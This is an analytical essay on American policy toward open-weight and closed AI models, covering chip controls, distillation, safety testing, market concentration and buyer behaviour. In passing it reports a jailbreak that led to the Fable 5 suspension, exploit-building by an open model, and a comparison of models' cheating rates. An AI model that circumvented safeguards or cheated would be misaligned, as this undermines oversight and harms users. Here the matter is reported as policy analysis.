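Amodei begins his post on Anthropic's website by denying that the company has ever advocated banning open-weight models. He calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them. He also agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control.

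He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress people. This danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public. The most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

His secondary fear is that models will be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or will pursue aims of their own. He thinks open weights may be riskier here because guardrails are very hard to apply to them, nobody can easily monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. But he says that stopping American businesses from using them would not help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He writes that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition", which he says has never been his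 goal.

He supports three measures:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. He thinks China cannot build stronger models than America's without American chips.
- **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** Copying takes far less computing than training from scratch, so he sees it as a partial way around the chip controls.
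- **Mandatory safety testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, would go through tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. For this to work, he says, China would have to take part, and he thinks it might in the case of biological weapons.

He rejects the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while a defence would take years even if everything went well.

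The signers mostly have software in mind. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent teams will find more flaws than one company. Developers can often fix a software flaw and distribute the fix within days, so this argument is reasonable for cybersecurity but much less so for a new biological virus. Amodei and the signers may each be right about their own example. The signers' analogy with open-source software is weaker, because nobody can yet read a large model's weights the way a programmer can read source code to see what it does.

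Amodei says that pre-release tests should determine how risky open models are and whether developers can reduce that risk. He also mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training that might make open weights safer. His position is more open-minded than his critics usually acknowledge, but its consequences depend on how the tests work.

### Would three measures add up to a ban?

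If Congress adopted all of them, Moonshot would get fewer chips, so its next model would arrive later. If the Commerce Department found that Moonshot had distilled Claude, it could put the company on the Entity List, and American firms would need a licence to deal with it. Moonshot's next model would also have to pass a safety test. A sensible tester would examine an open model without its safety tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, while a closed model with the same abilities could pass with its filters and monitoring in place. American businesses might lose access to every Chinese open-weights model near the frontier, even though no rule would forbid open weights.

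Even before Amodei's post, advocates of open models feared that treating distillation as theft could restrict open-weight models in practice, including ones that developers had built independently, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). It is hard to prove that no copied text entered a training set of trillions of tokens, especially now that the web is full of chatbots' answers.

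The objection is strong but not conclusive. Unequal test results are fair if the risks are unequal, and testers should examine whatever the public will receive. That includes the version of an open model with its safeguards removed, and it should include the version of a closed model that an attacker can reach with a few hundred dollars' worth of jailbreaks. American developers could also publish open models that pass, and Amodei's exemption would leave most small ones alone. His measures would therefore fall well short of a general ban on open weights, but they could come close to banning the best Chinese models, which in July 2026 were most of the serious competition.

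The hardest case is a Chinese developer that refuses to be tested. Letting American businesses keep using its models would make the testing rule ineffective, while barring them from doing so would be the prohibition that Amodei calls useless against attackers. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, published by Just Security, takes the second course, proposing to let models into the market only once they pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. Amodei hopes to avoid the choice by persuading China to join in.

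Anthropic's lobbying in Massachusetts shows fairly clearly what it wants from testing in practice. It endorsed a version of a state bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, public reports, and civil penalties for noncompliance. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without these requirements. Either version would be hard to justify for a small developer of a harmless model, so the case for each depends on where the capability threshold is set.

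### The government switches off Fable 5

The letter's signers argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Anthropic's customers had seen such a failure six weeks earlier.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, it disabled both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak (RANE, 2026). Anthropic said the government had shown it only a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The flaws were minor and already known, and Anthropic found that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

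This is an argument from marginal risk, like those made for releasing open weights. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, noticed the resemblance and thought Anthropic had made the letter's case on its own behalf. That slightly overstates the similarity, because Anthropic was defending a model that it could monitor and patch, and it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. It objected that this order was neither fair nor transparent.

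The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) quoted. By then, House members of both parties had called the order a significant new use of export controls and asked whether other companies should expect the same treatment, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026).

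If Fable 5 had been dangerous, the ability to switch it off within hours would have been a great advantage, and nobody could have done the same to K3 after 27 July. But a closed model can be withdrawn just as easily for a poor reason. A hospital or software company that depended on Fable lost it without warning for 19 days, whereas one running downloaded weights could have carried on. With closed models, the public has to trust both the developer and the government to use the power of recall well.

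### Who gained from which position

Every participant had money at stake. The last column is an inference from each one's business, not a finding about its motives.

| Participant | Position in July 2026 | Likely commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No ban, but chip controls, action on distillation and mandatory tests | Fewer cheap rivals near the frontier |
| OpenAI and Google | Signed the letter a few days late | Limits would help their closed models, but refusing to sign would cost goodwill |
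| Nvidia | Against restricting open weights | More organizations running their own models, and buying chips to do it |
| Start-ups such as Perplexity and Replit | Against | Cheap models to build products on |
| Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz | Against | Lower costs for the start-ups they own |
| Moonshot | Published the weights | Users it lacked the computing capacity to serve itself |

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first 25 signers sold access to a closed frontier model, so they had little to lose by supporting competition. Nvidia also has a direct interest in chip sales, which Amodei's first measure would limit. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips for K3, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

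The letter did not commit its signatories to publishing anything, and a company can sincerely support open weights while deciding model by model which to release. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023. In November 2026, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post, listed Meta's Muse Glimmer among American open-weight models. It was the only Meta model listed, though the list gave only examples.

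OpenAI's signature is harder to interpret. The company had published the open-weights gpt-oss models, and a spokesperson said that Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness". But its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had warned that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism", and The Decoder reports that the company was said to be still lobbying against open weights. The letter is vague enough that a company could sign it and still ask for a national framework that suits closed developers.

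David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, made the most direct accusation, writing that the leading closed laboratories were already a duopoly by revenue and wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. In August he repeated that Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily meet, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's preferred measures would all hurt its cheaper rivals. However, Amodei publicly opposed the measure that would have hurt them most, a ban on business use, and said it would be protectionist. His opposition ran against Anthropic's commercial interest, so it deserves more weight than the signature of a company with no frontier model to protect. It doesn't show that the rest of his programme is free of self-interest.

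### From a threatened ban to a disclosure rule

The House Select Committee on China and the Homeland Security Committee had been investigating American companies' use of Chinese models since April. Their Republican chairmen published the results on 20 November in a report, which the Select Committee announced under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

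Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on computing and operation for each of 25 Chinese model families it had deployed. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

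The chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, when Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove their equipment. They point to new licences that require some large customers to negotiate, and to reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. The warning is fair for future versions but applies less to a model that a company has already downloaded. Anthropic's customers had also just learned that an American supplier could become unavailable overnight.

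The chairmen's evidence of danger is more serious. An American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen also cite public reports that whoever broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, capable open models are now causing harm outside simulations, though the reports don't show whether the attacker could have done the same with other tools.

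*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarizes the report's 12 recommendations, which include an American open-weight initiative, an inventory of the AI components in products, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a bar on using those models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Some of the recommendations would have opposite effects on entrenchment. Barring Chinese models would remove cheap competition from part of the market, while federal computing for American open-weight developers would increase competition. The bar may be sensible for a power grid, where a hidden flaw could be disastrous, but it would do nothing about an attacker like the one in South Korea, who wasn't a federal contractor.

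By 18 November, the government had not imposed the ban that seemed possible in July. Reuters reported that day that the administration was considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, in the hope of discouraging it without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Disclosure would let customers weigh the risk. It could also scare companies away from good software, and the closed developers would be the obvious alternative for many of them.

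## The market record: why buyers pay for closed models

Most of what companies spend on access to language models goes to closed models, although open-weight models cost far less and are only months behind. This spending supports the safety claim if buyers pay more because closed models behave more safely. It supports the entrenchment claim if they pay more because they lack a good alternative, and if RLHF-style tuning is one reason the alternatives fall short.

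### How concentrated is the market?

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in revenue. Anthropic's November 2026 filing gave a run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) of $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026) puts OpenAI's at about $70 billion, but that figure is uncertain because *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put it at just over $40 billion as recently as late August. Run rates don't measure profit, and they barely reflect the use of open-weight models, whose developers earn nothing when someone else runs a copy.

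Anthropic overtook OpenAI only recently. Anthropic's run rate was $1 billion at the start of 2025, and OpenAI's was $13 billion that August. If having a huge number of users and their feedback secured a company's position, OpenAI should have been very hard to overtake. But Anthropic was not a small newcomer, so its rise is weak evidence about the prospects of a start-up without billions of dollars.

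The best public source of usage figures is OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. In the week to 22 November 2026, Chinese models, most of them open-weight, processed 111 trillion of its 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). But Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had roughly half of the spending on OpenRouter with only about 12% of the tokens. On 30 November, Google's models passed Anthropic's in daily spending for the first time that year, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026).

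Token counts favour cheap models that do bulk work. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that agents sent 79% of tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025, and an agent may reread its own work hundreds of times during one task. Counting requests instead changes the ranking. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that in June the five biggest models by tokens were all open-weight, but Google handled 28.7% of requests, and Anthropic and OpenAI together handled about another 20%. OpenRouter's data also omit companies that buy directly from a developer or run a model on their own machines.

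Download counts are even less useful. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, but nobody can download closed models, so the counts can't show how the market divides between open and closed. They also don't measure use, because one copy may serve millions of requests or none.

Economists often summarize concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's market share in percent:

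HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of 100 equal firms scores 100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, published market shares for language models in mid-2025, based on companies' production use. Aigazine reports the firm's newer shares for 2025, and 42neurons' *Enterprise LLM API market share by usage (leading providers)* adds that several small developers of open models held the remaining 4%.

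| Developer | Mid-2025 share | Squared | Later 2025 share | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 32% | 1,024 | 40% | 1,600 |
| OpenAI | 25% | 625 | 27% | 729 |
| Google | 20% | 400 | 21% | 441 |
| Meta | 9% | 81 | 8% | 64 |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 1 | among the others | |
| Others | 13% | 0 to 169 | 4% | 0 to 16 |
| **Index** | | **2,131 to 2,300** | | **2,834 to 2,850** |

The ranges allow for the others being anything from many tiny firms to a single one. The two surveys had different samples, so the increase may not be real, but both results are well above 1,800. A survey by a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, put OpenAI's share of companies' spending at about 56%. That share alone would contribute 3,136 points. Each investor's survey ranked a company that investor had backed first, which is a reason to distrust the exact shares, but the market is highly concentrated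 by either investor's figures.

The index doesn't show which firm holds which share. The enterprise market stayed concentrated from the end of 2023 to mid-2025, but the share held by OpenAI, the leader at the start, fell from half to about a quarter, by Menlo's figures.

### A sixfold difference in price

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) examines why closed models keep their customers. Nagle and Yue matched daily usage and prices for every model on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 with scores on four public benchmarks. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and took about 96% of the revenue, at roughly six times the price of open models.

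The difference in measured performance was much smaller. Open models averaged about 90% of the closed models' score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Nagle and Yue also found that the best open model took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model's GPQA score in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks in the first half of 2025.

Their price data shows how closed weights give a developer power over price. Sixteen companies sold access to DeepSeek-V3 and had to compete with one another, while only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five outlets offered Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price, so Anthropic was probably setting it. A developer that withheld its weights would have this power even if its model had no safety tuning.

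To see whether price and quality explained buyers' choices, Nagle and Yue fitted this equation to July's data:

log(tokens) = β_P log(price) + β_B · (benchmark scores) + β_O · (open) + error

The coefficient β_O measures how much less buyers use an open model than a closed one with the same price and benchmark scores. Estimates ranged from about −1.0 to −2.1. Since e^(−1.0) is 0.37 and e^(−2.1) is 0.12, open models received 63% to 88% fewer tokens than comparable closed ones. But the result loses statistical significance in versions of the equation that let benchmark scores matter differently for open and closed models. Nagle and Yue also say the equation describes a pattern and can't establish its cause.

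They then looked for cases where an open model was both cheaper and better than a closed one. Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 0.75 on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.67 and cost $2.00, but buyers used GPT-4.1 far more. If everyone had switched in such cases, average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. Extrapolating to the whole market, they estimated savings of $24.8 billion for 2025. That extrapolation is bold because OpenRouter had just under 1% of the market. Buyers could also have made some of the savings by moving to a cheaper closed model.

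Much of the spending that looks irrational went to models that people bought mainly for a job the study didn't measure. In one week of September 2025, Anthropic took $2.7 million of the $4.2 million that the leading closed models earned on OpenRouter. Programming made up 60% of Anthropic's usage there, according to Tunguz (2025). The study's only coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench, consists of competition puzzles, which are quite unlike the work of changing a large existing program.

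The 80% figure is also out of date. Open models accounted for nearly a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025 and probably more than half by November 2026. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open source, says open models power about a third of usage but earn 4% of revenue. Those two figures come from different periods, since the 4% dates from the summer of 2025, when open models accounted for only a fifth of the tokens.

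### How far behind are open-weight models?

Buyers have reasons to care about the remaining capability gap between open and closed models, though its size depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on its index by an average of four months since January 2026. That gap is similar to the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, Epoch estimated that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

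The forum post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. The most likely reason is that developers can deliberately tune a model for a public test, or the test's questions can leak into the training data. A buyer's own work is more like a private test, so the shorter estimates may understate the lag a buyer would see.

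A model that lags behind can still be harmful. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3 used Firefox security fixes that users hadn't yet received to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Small differences in ability can also matter a lot to a buyer whose agent works in many steps. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and a cheaper one 97%, and a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed. The first model finishes 82% of tasks (0.99²⁰) and the second 54% (0.97²⁰). If an engineer has to repair every failure, the price of tokens hardly matters. This invented example shows how a rational buyer could pay six times as much for a model with a slightly better score. According to Shrivastava's summary, Mozilla's report found closed models still ahead on long, complex tasks like this.

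### Service, habit and legal cover

Capability can't be the whole explanation, because many developers who use open models don't complain about their quality. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers, conducted with Mozilla. It found that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models had them in production, compared with 63% of those using closed models. Performance was among the least common complaints about open models. Developers had more trouble deploying them, keeping them updated and managing the machines they ran on.

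Large companies had little more success than small ones in getting open models into production. The production rate for open models rose only from 53% at small firms to 57% at the largest, while for closed models it rose from 54% to 73%. SlashData infers that money and expertise can't solve the problem until better tools exist. Another possible explanation is that large companies have stricter approval procedures, which an established supplier knows how to satisfy. The survey probably understates how much capability matters, because people who rejected open models for poor quality wouldn't appear among their users.

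Reliability in this sense is a service that companies can also sell for open models. According to Shrivastava, 67% of AI projects with support from an established vendor reached production, compared with 33% of those that firms built alone. Firms that build alone may also attempt more unusual projects, so vendor support may not explain the whole difference. Buyers of a closed service also risk losing access to the model, as Anthropic's customers did when Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days.

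Switching costs are real but easy to overrate, because a supplier can keep its customers and still lose its lead in a growing market. Only 11% of teams changed their model supplier in the year before mid-2025, while 66% moved to a newer model from the same supplier, according to The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. A team that has spent months adjusting its prompts to one model has good reason to stay. Yet OpenAI's share of the same market halved within two years. Companies' spending on models more than doubled in six months, so much of the new money could go to other suppliers without anyone leaving OpenAI.

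OpenRouter's users can change models with very little technical effort, yet they mostly chose closed ones in 2025. Something other than technical difficulty must have kept them from choosing open models. Some may not have known about newer models. Nagle and Yue also met organizations that believed an open model would expose their data to competitors, or that a Chinese model running on American servers would send queries to China.

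Distribution helps the incumbents sell to other buyers. Amazon and Google offer Anthropic's models through their clouds, where many companies already have accounts. According to Fortune, the typical large company signed one contract with a leading developer in 2024 and has sent everything through it since.

There is little evidence on legal risk. Nagle and Yue suggest that an established supplier gives buyers someone to sue, while a small host may not, but they don't test this. In Mozilla's survey, 31% named licence terms as a priority and 26% named ownership. Those concerns could favour an open model with a permissive licence over a closed one, but would count against a model like Kimi K3, whose licence requires some large sellers to negotiate.

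### Do buyers pay for safety?

No published survey or demand study isolates what buyers will pay for safer model behaviour. Several come close enough to be misread.

In Menlo's 2024 survey, which Willison (2024) quotes, "security and safety considerations" were the most common reason for moving to a new model, at 46%, just ahead of price at 44% and performance at 42%. The question combined security with safety, which are different concerns. A bank that worries about leaks of customer records has a security concern, as it would with an email provider, but it may not care how the model answers someone who wants to read a partner's messages.

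A 2025 McKinsey survey has the same problem. Among executives who preferred closed systems, 72% said that closed systems gave them tighter control over risk and governance, according to Dataconomy (2025). That control could come from refusals and filters, but also from audit logs, contracts or phone support. ITPro reports that Nagle has named "perceived safety" as one reason for choosing familiar brands. His paper with Yue lists safety and alignment in a table of possible explanations, alongside writing style and invented facts, but the data can't separate them.

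Buyers may not pay much for safety tuning as such. They benefit directly from an agent that doesn't delete their files, but much less from refusals that protect strangers. They also had little information about how models differed in safety before Gray Swan published its comparison of cheating rates in December 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash did very badly in that comparison, but the day before it was published, OpenRouter users were spending more on Google's models than on Anthropic's. One day's spending is very weak evidence, and much of it may have gone to Google models that behaved better. A proper test would offer buyers models that differ only in their rate of harmful answers, and measure how much more they would pay for the safer one.

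So far, the market record neither supports nor refutes the argument that customers have already chosen closed models for their safety. Executives who say they trust closed models more are reporting a belief about safeguards, which vary widely among closed models.

### Tuning beside computing power

In *Old Moats for New Models*, the innovation scholars Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj focus on factors other than feedback, which would be the scarce resource if tuning were the main source of incumbents' power. They start from two ideas in the economics of innovation. Appropriability is a firm's ability to keep control of the knowledge it creates. Complementary assets are whatever else a firm needs to turn that knowledge into a successful product, such as factories or a sales network.

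They expect appropriability to be weak in AI, because neither patents nor secrecy will keep rivals out for long. Profit should then go to whoever controls the complementary assets. They name six:

- computing infrastructure
- the capacity to serve a model to customers
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks and metrics
- large stores of private training data
- data network effects, where use of a model generates information that improves it

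They forecast a market in which a few large developers make foundation models and newcomers can only build applications on top of them, much as app makers depend on Apple and Google.

RLHF-style tuning bears on three of the six. Preference data is a kind of private training data, users' reactions could produce network effects, and safety tuning is part of safety procedures. Counting safety procedures among the six means that the same work is both a protection and a barrier to competitors. A company with a testing team, filters and a record of handling incidents can sell to a cautious hospital, while a start-up with an equally good model may have to build all that first.

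Computing power, however, costs far more than human ratings. Parekh puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at $895 billion. Even at the highest price per comparison, a set of human ratings as large as Llama 2's would cost $14.2 million, about one part in 63,000. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the commitments run for years and cover serving customers as well as training, but no plausible correction would make the ratings the bigger obstacle. Moonshot also had to turn away new subscribers in July because it lacked computing capacity.

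Whether user data creates network effects is still an open question. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that user data stopped being central to progress once reinforcement learning on checkable tasks took over, since developers now compete to build good training environments. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), however, describes an area where closed laboratories could pull ahead of open models, perhaps by reinforcement learning directly on users' feedback. If that happens, tuning would become a much more important source of market power than it has been.

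Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open competition might be a "rogue" technology giant that published its models to hurt its rivals. They had Meta in mind, but Chinese companies have mostly taken over that role. Competition in the American market therefore depends on firms that the American government has several reasons to restrict.

### Is some market power useful?

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, argue that AI is not a natural monopoly, which is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Railways are the standard example, because a second track between two towns mostly wastes money. AI resembles railways in that training a leading model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap. But Goldstein and Salib point out that a rival can train an equally good model six months later for a fraction of the cost, so the best models soon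 become cheap commodities.

Prices for a fixed level of ability fit the view that AI models are a commodity. Mozilla estimates that the price of performance comparable to GPT-4's fell from about $20 per million tokens to $0.40 in three years. Revenue fits that view less well, because the leading developers still collect most of the money even though others have been close behind since at least 2024. Buyers evidently value being six months ahead more than they would if models were a commodity.

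Goldstein and Salib add that some market power might be good for the public. If rivals could immediately copy each model, competition would push its price down to the cost of running it, and the developer would never recover the cost of training it. Few investors would then fund the next model. Patents rest on the same reasoning. Price controls on AI could therefore leave customers with worse models and, in the long run, higher prices. Goldstein and Salib recommend that governments do nothing for now.

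This is a fair defence of the profits a company earns by having the best model, but not of profits from keeping rivals out by other means. A developer that profits from an exclusive cloud contract, or from a rule that only it can satisfy, has less reason to improve its models.

In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology makes the case for acting early, identifying four chokepoints that large technology companies can exploit: computing, data, access to models, and distribution. Corrigan accepts that too much competition can discourage innovation. The relationship is an inverted U, in which some competition encourages firms to innovate but a great deal leaves them too little profit to invest.

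Corrigan's best example is AT&T, whose telephone monopoly paid for Bell Labs and so for much of modern electronics. The company also withheld the answering machine and other inventions that might have hurt its business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement made it license more than 7,800 patents, and innovation that built on them later rose by 15% outside telecommunications. The monopoly funded the inventions, as Goldstein and Salib would predict, but the public got the full benefit only after the government intervened.

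Corrigan wants more competition among computing providers, fairer conditions for those who build models and applications, and open distribution channels. He warns that waiting could make the present market structure harder to change. His worry that American developers would all pursue the same approach and be surprised by developments abroad looks justified in hindsight. His list of dominant firms is somewhat dated, since Anthropic and OpenAI have become giants themselves, though both still depend on others for computing.

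The disagreement depends largely on whether fast followers will keep coming. They need chips, many of them learn from the leaders' outputs, and they have to keep publishing models at a loss, at least at first. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs to the developer. If the United States restricted the best Chinese models for security reasons, it would also remove much of the competition that Goldstein and Salib rely on when they advise leaving the market alone.
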